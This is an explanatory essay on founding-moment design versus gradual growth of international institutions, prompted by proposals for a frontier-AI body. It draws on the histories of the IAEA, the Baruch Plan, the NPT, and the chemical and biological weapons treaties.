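# Founding-moment design and gradual growth of international AI institutions

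## Two ways of building an international body

States create international organisations, usually by treaty, to do work that no state can do well alone, such as tracking nuclear material or judging trade disputes. Some had inspectors, a budget and nearly every relevant state as a member from their first year. Others began with a small office and a yearly meeting, and took on their most important work decades later.

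The difference became a practical matter for artificial intelligence in September 2026, when 22 leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" for frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Such an institution could start with the staff, money and legal powers to do everything its founders want. It could also start as an office that collects incident reports and calls meetings, and gain the rest later if governments want it.

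### Founding bargain and gradual growth

A founding bargain is the agreement that creates an international body and fixes its first powers, budget, members and rules for later changes. The body's founding endowment is the powers, money and members it has when it starts work. Gradual growth is any later gain in tasks, powers, money or members, whether through a member vote, a practice that takes hold or another treaty.

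A body's mandate, meaning what its members have authorised it to do, can be much wider than what its staff do. Some powers in the founding text may be dormant, meaning that nobody uses them or that nobody could use them in practice. A body with an impressive treaty may therefore still have started weak.

Most long-standing international bodies combine the two routes. The UN Charter came out of long planning and hard bargaining, but *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) points out that states have since admitted new members, changed the Security Council and created specialised agencies. The paper also observes that Japan and Germany could not reverse the 1944–45 decision that shut them out of the Council. Neither has a permanent seat today, and the founding powers have kept their privileges. European integration relied more on gradual growth.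 Governments signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957, accepted majority voting in the Single European Act of 1986, and agreed at Maastricht in 1992 to give up national control of money.

### Five measures

It would be convenient to rank bodies on one scale from weak to strong. Koremenos and her co-authors considered this and rejected it, because a single score merges features that vary separately. They compare institutions on membership, scope, centralisation, control (mainly voting rules) and flexibility. For the narrower question of how bodies begin and grow, four features matter most:

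- Powers: what the staff or governing organs may do without going back to every member for permission. At the light end the International Monetary Fund collects and publishes its members' balance-of-payments figures. Much further along, panels of the World Trade Organization (WTO) rule on whether a country broke trade rules, although the injured country still has to do the retaliating itself.
- Money: how much there is, and who can withhold it. Assessed contributions are compulsory payments that members make under a formula, and they give a body an income that it can plan around. Voluntary gifts leave more control with the donor.
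- Members: which states belong, which often matters more than how many. Many states produce some oil or copper, but a few dominate the world's output, and a body without those few governs little. States outside may also evade the rules or undermine them.
- Rule of change: the procedure by which members can alter the body's powers or obligations, such as unanimity, a qualified majority or a new treaty.

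The rule of change is easy to overlook at the founding, but it strongly affects how a body can grow later. Suppose each member would accept a given new power with 95% probability, independently of the others. Under unanimity, a body of 20 members would adopt it about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20}$), and a body of 190 members about 0.006% of the time. The independence assumption is wrong, probably by a lot, because real governments bargain, follow one another and trade favours. Still, a large membership combined with a unanimity rule makes later growth hard, and founders often choose both.

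The fifth measure is the number of years between a body's founding and its gaining the powers it is best known for. Deciding which powers those are takes some judgement. The European project took 11 years (1957 to 1968) to become a customs union, but 35 years to reach even the treaty for a common currency. A dormant power should count only from when somebody first uses it. Counting from the founding date can also leave out earlier work. The literature review *International AI Institutions* relays a point by the scholar Roberts that almost two decades of multilateral assessments came before the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that assesses climate science for governments.

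### The case for a strong start

One argument is that great wars create an opportunity to build international institutions. Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, studied the settlements that followed such wars, with 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945 as the turning points. War destroys the old order and gives the winner what he calls a "windfall" of power. The winner can dominate the other states, withdraw, or try to turn its temporary advantage into lasting rules. To establish such rules, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither bully nor desert them, so it accepts limits on its own power in return for their long-term commitment. The United States did this on the largest scale between 1944 and 1951, with the UN, the Bretton Woods institutions (the Monetary Fund and the World Bank) and the NATO alliance.

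Founding moments are rare, and in Ikenberry's account states do most of their order-building around them. Governments that accept a weak body at such a moment, planning to strengthen it later, may find that the willingness to do so has gone.

His theory fits AI only in part. In his account, the chance to build new institutions comes after major wars, and a run of alarming incidents is a much smaller shock. The leading state also does the building, whereas nobody signed the 2026 call on behalf of the United States or China. He also argues that democracies can bind themselves more credibly than other states, which implies that a bargain between Washington and Beijing would be harder than one among the Western allies. However, he holds that a wider gap in power gives weaker states more reason to want binding institutions, and the gap in frontier AI is wide.

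The window could also close as governments learn where they stand. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal note that uncertainty about the future can, under certain conditions, make cooperation easier. The usual intuition is that a government that can't tell whether it will end up ahead or behind has some reason to accept rules it could tolerate either way. That reason weakens once the government knows it is ahead.

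In the narrow sense that Pierson (2000) uses in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, path dependence means that each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because reversing course becomes harder. He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next is 2/3, and after two reds it is 3/4. Three reds in a row therefore have probability $\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac34 = \frac14$, twice the rate for a fair coin. The mix eventually settles, but nobody can predict where. Early draws affect the result most. The first added ball raises its colour's share from 50% to 67%, while one added to an urn of 100 raises it by less than a percentage point.

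Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to this. Collective projects take a lot of money and effort to start, and people back whatever they expect others to back. Officials build skills and relationships around the existing arrangement, and those who hold authority can use it to rewrite the rules in their own favour. The corrections that work in markets are weak in politics, which has no prices, and where politicians have short horizons and procedures tend to protect the status quo. So a worse arrangement can become locked in. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, applies this to AI, arguing that early decisions about new institutions will constrain or catalyse later governance. An AI forum with no powers would soon have its own diplomats, budget lines and annual calendar, and anyone who later proposed an inspectorate would have to displace the forum or get its members' consent.

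Pierson's evidence in the article is mostly national, and it shows survival more than strength. He cites a count of 58 American voluntary associations that at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (half that for single-sex groups), of which 26 were still above that threshold. But an association can last a century without gaining any new authority. The urn model also rewards being early rather than being big, so it can be used to argue for a small body that opens next year over a grand one that opens in ten years.

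The last argument is that some tasks are worth little when half done. Pierson calls many political goals "lumpy": a bill passes or fails, and coming second may count for nothing. Verification (checking by inspection, measurement or records that a party does what it promised) can have the same character, and a small calculation shows why. Koremenos and her colleagues gauge an enforcement problem by how much a state must value the future for cooperation to pay. Say that a state earns 3 in each round while everyone complies, 5 while it cheats unnoticed, and 1 once the others find out and the deal collapses. Let $d$ be the weight that it gives to the next round relative to this one, and $k$ the number of rounds before the others notice. Complying pays if

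$$\frac{3}{1-d} \;\ge\; \frac{5(1-d^k) + d^k}{1-d}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad d^k \ge \tfrac12 .$$

If cheating is detected after one round, any state with $d$ of at least 0.5 keeps the deal. If detection takes two rounds, $d$ must be at least 0.71, and if it takes four, at least 0.84. A state with $d = 0.7$ therefore complies when inspectors need one round to detect cheating, but cheats when they need two. If half the inspectors take twice as long, half the budget produces no compliance from that state. This is a toy model. Real cheating comes in degrees, and slow inspection still restrains patient governments. But the model gives a reason to doubt that verification can always start at a tenth of its proper size and deliver a tenth of the benefit.

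### The case for a small start

States may refuse to sign a stronger agreement. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes international agreements by how binding their obligations are, how precise they are, and how far states delegate interpretation and disputes to a third party. Hard law scores high on all three, while soft law is weaker on at least one. Abbott and Snidal acknowledge that hard law has real advantages but find that few institutions come close to it. They argue that states choose softer forms when those forms solve their problem better. Soft arrangements are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty, give states ways to handle uncertainty, and make compromise easier between governments that want different things.

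Uncertainty may be the most serious of these considerations for AI. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, starts from the observation that states may not commit at all if they expect changing circumstances to alter an agreement's value to them. If so, comparing a strong body with a weak one does not help, because states would never create the strong one. The general climate may also discourage strong new bodies. *International AI Institutions* describes strong pressures on states to stretch existing norms or adapt existing organisations before founding new ones, and a shift in US policy from treaties towards nonbinding agreements.

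Concern about lock-in can also support starting small. Stix points out that experts disagree about where AI is heading, so it is difficult and perhaps impossible to say now which governance frameworks will be needed. She also holds that institutions are hard to change once they exist. Together, these points suggest that a small body would have less to undo than one founded on a detailed agreement in 2026, which could lock in mistakes such as a threshold based on the wrong quantity or inspectors trained to look in the wrong buildings.

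How much flexible terms help depends on what states are uncertain about. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal separate uncertainty about the state of the world, about other states' behaviour, and about their preferences. Environmental problems mostly involve uncertainty about the state of the world, because the science is unsettled. In the later Cold War, each superpower knew the other's forces fairly well but was unsure what the other wanted. Flexible terms help when the state of the world is uncertain, they argue, but don't reveal whether another party is cheating. Nobody knows quite what the next AI systems will be able to do, and outsiders can't easily see what a developer is training, so AI seems to have both problems, and flexible terms would address only the first.

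A small body could still start by collecting information, the least intrusive job that states can give a central office. If its staff publish accurate figures for some years and keep confidential ones confidential, governments have a reason to trust them with something more sensitive. The staff also learn which measurements work before any state's treaty obligations depend on them. Koremenos and her co-authors treat this trial and error as deliberate design, in which states modify an institution in stages as circumstances change. States can also move an issue to another institution. The countries that generate most patents moved intellectual property to the WTO, where enforcement was better, although it looks like a natural job for the World Intellectual Property Organization. Founders of a small body should therefore worry somewhat that the powers they hoped to add might go to a competitor,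 but the example should also reassure anyone who fears that a weak first attempt permanently prevents a stronger one.

An international body doesn't have to be small to be revisable, though. Some treaties have escape clauses, which let a member suspend a rule in an emergency while the rest of the arrangement stands. Others expire unless the parties renegotiate them; commodity agreements typically run for five to seven years. In a random sample of agreements, Koremenos found that states use fixed terms more when uncertainty and their aversion to risk are greater, and less when fixed terms are more burdensome. Governments nervous about a permanent AI inspectorate could in principle grant strong powers for six years. At the end of the term, they would have to renegotiate the whole treaty, with every member free to leave, and the body would have to recruit inspectors who knew that their jobs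 might end with the treaty.

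## The nuclear agency: a rejected grand plan and forty years of added powers

Governments first tried to create a strong international agency for nuclear energy. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission and asked it how to keep the technology peaceful. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed a body that would own much of the world's nuclear industry. The plan failed, and in 1957 a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), opened in Vienna. Its inspectors gained most of their present rights over the next forty years.

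### What the 1946 authority would have owned

A group of consultants led by David Lilienthal drew up the design for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. Their central chapter, which Atomic Archive reproduces online as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, argues that inspection alone cannot enforce a ban on the bomb. As long as nations ran their own uranium mines and large reactors, inspectors would have to work out whether each lawful plant secretly served an unlawful purpose. The consultants therefore wanted to end national control of the dangerous plants.

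An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, do all the mining and refining, and hold the stocks. It would build and run the plants that could make bomb material, such as the American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Nations and companies would keep the safer work, including small research reactors, under licence from the Authority and with leased fuel.

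Allowing only the Authority to mine uranium would have made cheating much easier to recognise. Suppose states may mine uranium and one mine in a hundred feeds a secret bomb programme. Someone who comes across a mine at random then has a 1% chance of having found that one, and still has to prove it. If only the Authority may mine, any other mine is clearly a violation. The consultants therefore expected that only raw materials would need large-scale inspection. They also thought that a pure inspection agency would struggle to find qualified people and keep up with the science, whereas engineers who designed and ran plants would notice trouble as they worked. They left some hard questions open, such as how to compensate the owners of the deposits and how to keep the stockpiles balanced between countries.

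Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, presented a revised version of the plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman refused to give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, and Baruch added mandatory inspections and the threat of sanctions. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offences that would carry penalties fixed in the treaty, ranging from possessing a bomb to running a dangerous project without a licence.

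Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block such penalties. Baruch asked them to give up the veto on this one subject. He reasoned that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving no time for a long debate. He left open which body would vote on the punishment and who would carry it out. In return, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how, but only once the control system was working.

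### Why Moscow refused

That order of steps would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign surveyors and give up control of its uranium while the United States still held bombs. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal that put disarmament first. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled Washington that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks.

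The cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show how Soviet leaders handled the talks. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, publicly condemned Baruch's plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly. In October a scientific adviser warned him that Moscow appeared to oppose any verification. In November Molotov got Stalin's approval to propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

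On 31 December 1946, the UN commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council ended the matter. According to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Energy Department history, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947.

Better terms might not have helped. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews other explanations, including worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. Stalin's determination is probably enough to explain the refusal, so the failure is weak evidence about whether a fairer plan could win over a less determined rival.

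The episode complicates Ikenberry's idea that great wars open a window for building institutions. Baruch spoke less than a year after the Second World War ended, well inside that window. The strongest state offered to limit its own power, as Ikenberry would expect, but it made the offer to its main rival and wanted the rival to accept controls first.

### Atoms for Peace and the Statute

By 1953 the Soviet Union had exploded several atomic devices. On 8 December President Eisenhower made a smaller proposal to the UN General Assembly, in a speech that became known as Atoms for Peace. Governments would give some uranium and fissile material (the kind that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would guard it and supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower conceded that the first contributions would be small. He thought it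 a great virtue that work could start "without the irritations and mutual suspicions" of trying to set up worldwide inspection.

The speech appears in Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's founding treaty and then worked there for more than two decades, and the IAEA published the book for its fortieth anniversary, so he writes with an insider's sympathy. His earlier essay, *Looking back*, explains that Eisenhower wanted the fuel bank to draw down American and Soviet stocks until neither side could launch a surprise knockout blow, with a monitored freeze on new production to follow eventually. Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for the agency, but by 1957 none seemed likely to be carried out soon.

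Eighty-one nations unanimously approved the founding treaty, called the Statute, in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. It needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from a group of five key countries: Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

On paper, Article XII of the Statute gives the agency broad rights to carry out safeguards, its term for checks that nuclear material stays out of weapons. Inspectors have access at all times to all places and data, and to anyone whose job involves the safeguarded items. The agency may also examine plant designs and require a country to deposit surplus fissile material with it.

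But these rights applied only to projects that the agency assisted or that governments chose to submit to it. The fuel bank received almost nothing, so few projects came through the agency. A country that bought its reactor directly from the United States dealt with American inspectors. As a result, Article XII went largely unused from the start.

### The first years

Before the Statute took effect, a temporary planning body called the preparatory commission drew up the agency's first programme. Fischer explains that the programme barely mentioned safeguards because the West, the Soviet Union and several leading developing countries disagreed too widely for anyone to forecast the safeguards work or its cost.

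In 1958 the United States agreed to let EURATOM, the atomic energy body of six European countries, inspect its own members. The agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. Western Europe was then the only region outside North America and the Soviet Union that was planning nuclear power on a large scale. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first head, telegraphed Eisenhower in protest, and the American representative on the agency's Board of Governors warned Washington that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". But the State Department cared more about tying West Germany into Western Europe, and EURATOM had a working inspection system while the IAEA had none.

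It also lost the agency Soviet support. Moscow distrusted West Germany above all and could no longer monitor its nuclear industry through the IAEA, so it sided with India and other critics of safeguards. In June 1958 India proposed that the agency should have no safeguards division for now. The Board rejected this by 17 votes to 6, and a month later Cole appointed the division's first member, a Canadian physicist named Roger Smith.

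### Safeguards plant by plant, 1961 to 1968

Japan and Canada wanted to break the deadlock. In January 1959 the Board approved, by 16 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions, a one-off set of safeguards for a Japanese research reactor that ran on Canadian uranium. Negotiating separate safeguards for every transfer would have been slow, so the staff drafted general rules. After many committee meetings, the Board adopted them on 31 January 1961, over Indian and Soviet opposition. The rules covered reactors with a thermal output of up to 100 megawatts, which in practice meant mostly research and experimental reactors.

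A companion document of June 1961 set rules for inspections. The agency had to give at least a week's notice, naming the inspector and listing the items the visit would cover. The host government could refuse an inspector, choose the route and send its own officials along. These rules were much more restrictive than Article XII, which provided for access at all times, but many governments were still shocked at the idea of admitting foreign inspectors. The first inspection took place in 1962, five years after the agency's founding, at a Norwegian research reactor that produced almost no power.

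In June 1963 the Soviet governor startled the Board by saying that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Fischer's explanations include that relations with Washington had improved after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and that Moscow had reason to regret helping China towards a bomb. He has no doubt that the underlying cause was Soviet concern about West Germany's nuclear programme.

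With both superpowers in favour, the Board expanded the rules quickly. It extended them to reactors of any size, and in 1965 it replaced them with a clearer document, INFCIRC/66. It added reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, in 1966 and plants that make fuel in 1968. Inspectors could now check most of the stages at which material might be diverted to weapons, but only at plants under an agreement.

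Many of those plants came under inspection because Washington began to insist that countries buying its nuclear equipment and fuel accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones. Every partner except Japan objected at first, preferring inspectors it knew to ones who might come from a hostile state, but they all depended on American supplies. In June 1964 the agency had agreements with 11 states, covering 36 reactors. By June 1970 it had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 78 reactors and four other plants.

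Inspectors also learned how hard some of the measurements were. In 1967 ten of them tested their methods on ten tons of used fuel at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York. They could account for all but 0.3% of the nuclear material. At a commercial plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, 0.3% would be 24 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. Lilienthal's group had this kind of difficulty in mind when it asked for ownership.

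### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the model agreement

Under the plant-by-plant rules, a country could accept safeguards on an imported reactor and build another one itself that was exempt from inspection. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), approved in 1968 and in force from 5 March 1970, closed that gap for its members. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to place virtually all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The treaty was in effect a second founding bargain, which gave the agency a far larger task and placed a legal duty on states without any amendment to the Statute.

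Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping the spread of bombs. Latin American countries, alarmed by the missile crisis, had also set a regional precedent in 1967 by opening for signature a treaty that required IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The agency concluded an agreement with Mexico on that basis in 1968, which gave it some practice before the global treaty took effect.

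The NPT left the details of inspection to agreements between each state and the IAEA. A committee open to all the agency's members wrote the model text, INFCIRC/153, between June 1970 and March 1971. The committee finished the text's 116 paragraphs in about eight months, while the Board had taken well over a year to write the much narrower rules of 1961. It probably helped that the agency's staff had prepared a draft from the 1960s rules and rehearsed a negotiation with Finland, and that the Soviet Union and the United States agreed that safeguards should be rigorous.

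The model agreement let inspectors follow all of a country's declared nuclear material throughout its nuclear industry. Each plant falls into one or more accounting zones, called material balance areas. Inspectors compare what entered a zone with what left and what remains, and they may take their own measurements instead of relying on the state's books. In exchange, the industrial countries that faced inspection won a large concession. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in places the state has declared. Fischer notes that access inside plants became even more restrictive than under the 1961 document.

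In other cases the agency could carry out a special inspection, which could go beyond the agreed points if the state consented or the Board judged it urgent and essential. The agency did not use this power for about two decades.

The 1958 concession to EURATOM now caused a problem. EURATOM's five members without nuclear weapons refused to ratify the NPT until they knew how the IAEA would inspect them, and they wanted EURATOM to do the inspecting while the IAEA made spot checks. Under the compromise, signed in April 1973, both bodies inspect, but EURATOM's staff spend more days in each plant. The agreement took effect in 1977, and the two sides settled the last disputes over individual plants in 1979. Japan demanded the same treatment and got it, on condition that it build a national system as effective and independent as EURATOM's.

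The agency also made smaller gains through practice. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called it peaceful, which exposed a weakness in the agency's agreements with countries outside the NPT. Those agreements banned the use of safeguarded material for "any military purpose" but did not mention explosives. In 1975 the agency was negotiating with Spain, which had not yet joined the treaty. Spain did not want to be the first to accept a new formula, so the two sides kept the old wording and exchanged letters that ruled out any nuclear explosive. Later agreements included the ban in the text.

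### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted inspections of its declared material, but it also ran a secret weapons programme that came to light only in 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. The Security Council's ceasefire terms then forced it to give the IAEA more access to its nuclear sites than any ordinary safeguards agreement provided. The consultants of 1946 had thought that the whole effort from mine to bomb would be too vast to hide. Iraq hid a large part of such an effort for years, though under the arrangement they had warned against, in which states run their own nuclear industries and inspectors check them.

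In response, the main exporting countries agreed to supply nuclear goods only to states that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The agency, acting on a European proposal, set up a voluntary system for reporting transfers of nuclear equipment and materials. In 1993 it also tried to use its special inspection power against North Korea, the second country caught violating its NPT safeguards agreement. North Korea refused and announced it would leave the treaty. The power had formally existed since 1971, but it proved hard to use on an unwilling state.

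In May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model text that states can add to their safeguards agreements. A state that accepts it must describe its nuclear industry from uranium mines to waste, including related research and the factories that make sensitive equipment. Inspectors may visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and may take environmental samples, because traces of dust can reveal undeclared enrichment. Routine inspections had until then mostly checked whether declared figures were right, and the protocol gave the agency a way to look for what states had not declared.

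States decide for themselves whether to accept it, and Iran had not done so when an opposition group exposed its secret programme in 2002. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) recounts what followed. IAEA inspectors found Iran in violation of the NPT, and the agency reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Iran accepted limits and closer monitoring in a 2015 deal, but the United States left the deal in 2018. The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself, and the Security Council's permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. For that reason, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) warns advocates of a similar agency for AI against copying the model blindly.

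### Money and staff

The IAEA's regular budget comes from assessed contributions. Fischer's tables, which end in 1995, show how it grew:

| Year | Regular budget | Staff | Member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | $5.2 million | 424 | 70 |
| 1970 | $12.3 million | 1,081 | 101 |
| 1995 | $251.2 million | 2,295 | 123 |

The nuclear agency's budget grew 48-fold in dollars from 1959 to 1995, but American consumer prices rose about fivefold, so the real increase was closer to ninefold. Wasil and colleagues report that the agency's membership had reached 178 by 2024.

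These figures cover the whole agency, including its work on reactor safety, medicine and farming. Safeguards cost only $354,000 in 1965, about 4% of the regular budget, and $1.27 million in 1970, about 10%. The safeguards division had one member in July 1958, and the agency held its first training course for inspectors in 1969, a year before the NPT took effect.

The 1971 committee kept safeguards on the assessed budget and reduced the share that poorer countries had to pay. Technical help for developing countries depends largely on voluntary contributions, which have been less reliable. Members pledged 95% of the target in 1980 and 71% in 1992. If safeguards had depended on voluntary contributions, governments that disliked inspection could have weakened it by giving less.

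### Did the small start work?

There is a good case that starting modestly helped the agency grow. The grand plan of 1946 produced no agency, while the agency created under the modest plan had agreements with 32 states by 1970. Some of the growth also built on earlier work. Inspectors practised on reactors whose owners had invited them, and Fischer credits the experience of the 1960s with much of the agency's readiness for the NPT. It also helped that the Board could adopt safeguards rules by majority vote. If it had needed unanimity, the Soviet Union and India could have blocked the decisions of 1959 and 1961. But a majority vote could not force a state to accept inspectors, so every extension still needed willing governments.

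But the IAEA's founders gave it a broad mandate, including a fuel bank, a role in reversing the arms race and inspection rights broader than those it later used. Governments then declined to use these powers. The broad mandate proved valuable later because the Statute already allowed the agency to apply safeguards when the parties to another treaty asked for them. The record therefore supports a small operation under a broad founding text much more than a narrow mandate that members hope to widen later.

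The slow start also did lasting damage. EURATOM became the inspector in Western Europe partly because it had an inspection system and the IAEA did not, and the IAEA spent much of the 1970s negotiating to regain a role there. This is close to Pierson's argument that early steps are hard to reverse, although the agency did regain most of what it had lost. France and China tested their first bombs, in 1960 and 1964, when the agency had barely begun inspecting, but a stronger IAEA probably would not have stopped either of them.

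On a less flattering reading, the agency grew only through a second founding bargain and a failure. Its two largest gains fit this account. The second bargain, the NPT, extended safeguards from single plants to whole countries, and Iraq's deception led to the search for undeclared work. Fischer sees a wider pattern, in which governments with advanced industries tended to keep the agency at a distance when nuclear energy was doing well. They accepted a larger role for it after the violations in Iraq and North Korea, and after the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

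The years from 1963 to 1968 fit this pattern less well. The agency gained authority over large reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel factories before the NPT took effect, and without any violation of its safeguards to prompt it. The main cause was a change in Soviet policy. While the Soviet Union opposed safeguards, several years of argument produced rules only for small reactors. In the five years after it began to support safeguards, the Board approved rules for nearly every kind of plant. Agreement between the superpowers explains the timing of both this expansion and the NPT better than anything the agency did.

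In 1968, the NPT's drafters could assign inspections to the IAEA, which already had a budget, trained staff and six years of inspection experience. The model safeguards agreement was ready a year after the treaty took effect. Without the IAEA, the superpowers could still have agreed on the treaty and created a new inspectorate for it, as governments later did for chemical weapons. EURATOM's members would have been happy to inspect themselves.

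## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with an inspectorate, one without

The 1993 treaty banning chemical weapons created an inspectorate, but the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons did not. The two are otherwise much alike. Both forbid states to make or keep the weapons, both define a weapon mainly by its purpose, and nearly every country belongs to both. The chemical treaty has an organisation of about 500 people in The Hague, while the biological treaty has an office of four in Geneva. Comparing them gives a rough test of how much a founding bargain matters, although the weapons, the industries and the decades differ too.

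### What the chemical treaty fixed at the start

Negotiators worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention for twelve years, by the count of the Denver Journal of International Law & Policy, and opened it for signature in January 1993. It took effect on 29 April 1997 and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The text gave the new body four things that it still relies on:

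- Declarations: each member must report its chemical weapons, the plants that made them, and the civilian plants that handle certain listed chemicals. The lists don't limit the ban. As WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains, any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as one, listed or not.
- Routine inspections: inspectors watch members destroy their stockpiles and visit civilian plants to check the declarations. The usual plan is 241 industry visits a year. For 2024 and 2025 it was 200, of which 130 were to plants that make organic chemicals outside the lists.
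- Challenge inspections: any member may demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The other member can't refuse, and may get only 12 hours' notice before the team lands.
- Assessed contributions: members pay according to the United Nations scale, adjusted for the OPCW's membership, and lose their vote if they fall two years behind. States that own chemical weapons also pay to destroy them.

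The drafters made a challenge inspection hard to stop. It goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members, vote against it within 12 hours. At the IAEA, by contrast, inspectors can insist on a special inspection only if the Board agrees, which can take 18 of its 35 votes. The inspected state may still cover sensitive equipment, negotiate over what the team sees, and wait up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before letting it inside the site's perimeter.

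The treaty also put pressure on states that stayed out. From 2000, its members stopped trading one group of listed chemicals with them, which gave chemical companies a reason to want their governments to join.

Members decide ordinary questions by consensus if they can and by a two-thirds vote if they can't. Amending the treaty is far harder, because a single vote against defeats an amendment.

### Four years of preparation

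A treaty organisation does not legally exist until enough states ratify the treaty, and the chemical weapons organisation needed trained inspectors almost at once. The signatories therefore set up a preparatory commission, as the IAEA's founders had, and this commission made detailed preparations for inspections. *The preparatory commission*, a 1993 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compares the negotiators to the treaty's architects and the commission to its construction crew.

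The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Final Report* (1997) describes how the commission prepared for a treaty without knowing when it would start. The commission began in The Hague in February 1993, had 162 member states, and decided everything by consensus. The treaty would take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, so the commission split its work into two phases. Until that ratification, a core of up to 123 staff would write manuals, specify equipment and plan computer systems. The ratification would then release a second budget, raise the number of posts to 229 and start inspector training.

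The plan allowed for the 65th ratification to come as early as July 1994, but Hungary provided it on 31 October 1996. The OPCW's spokesman later told a Stanley Center interviewer that everyone had expected the treaty about two years sooner. The split kept the delay fairly cheap, because the commission did not have to pay idle inspectors, and its core budget fell from 34.4 million guilders in 1994 to 24.9 million in 1996. But it also led to a rush at the end. In mid-April 1997, two weeks before the treaty took effect, only 175 of the 229 posts were filled.

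Still, 148 inspectors had started training in January, and the commission had bought about 15,000 items of equipment and opened a laboratory. OPCW inspectors began work in June 1997, within weeks of the treaty taking effect, whereas the IAEA took five years to carry out its first inspection. By January 1998, according to OPCW (1998), 126 inspectors and assistants were in service and another 79 were in training, drawn from more than 35 countries, including Cuba, Iran and the United States.

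The commission's core budgets came to 115.5 million guilders, about €52 million at the rate later fixed for the euro. Gifts added well under 1%. Dues were compulsory, but 97 of the 162 states still owed money for the second-phase budget in April 1997, and their debt came to 37% of the total. Because of the consensus rule, the commission also left some issues unresolved, several of them about verification, and passed a list of them to the members' first conference.

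The OPCW's budget was roughly 140 million guilders (€64 million) in 1998, its first full year. Around 2020 it was about €70 million, a decrease in real terms, and the organization had about 500 staff. The OPCW started at roughly the size its members thought the job needed and stayed there, whereas the nuclear agency grew over its first decades.

The founding membership was less certain than the budget. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect with 87 parties, including the United States, which had ratified it only four days earlier. Russia did not join until November 1997. The two countries held more than nine-tenths of the chemical weapons that members have ever declared, but the ratification rule would have let the treaty take effect without either.

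### Stockpiles destroyed, challenges never made

Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. The treaty gave them ten years to destroy the weapons and allowed an extension of up to five more, to April 2012. In 2011, when it was clear that Russia and the United States would miss the final deadline, members voted 101 to 1, with only Iran against, to require closer reporting instead of imposing penalties. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last declared munitions in July 2023, 26 years after the treaty took effect. The leniency looks sensible in hindsight because both countries kept paying for the work and admitting inspectors, which mattered more than meeting the deadline.

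OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reported that, as of July 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. Nor had any member invoked the treaty's formal procedure for investigating alleged use. Governments have instead requested improvised missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom.

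Several explanations seem plausible. A state that accuses another risks embarrassment if it is wrong, may have to reveal an intelligence source even if it is right, and may face a challenge in return. The accused state would also have four and a half days to clean a laboratory. Supporters of the power can reply that the threat of an inspection deters cheating even if nobody carries one out. That is hard to test, though the threat did not deter Syria.

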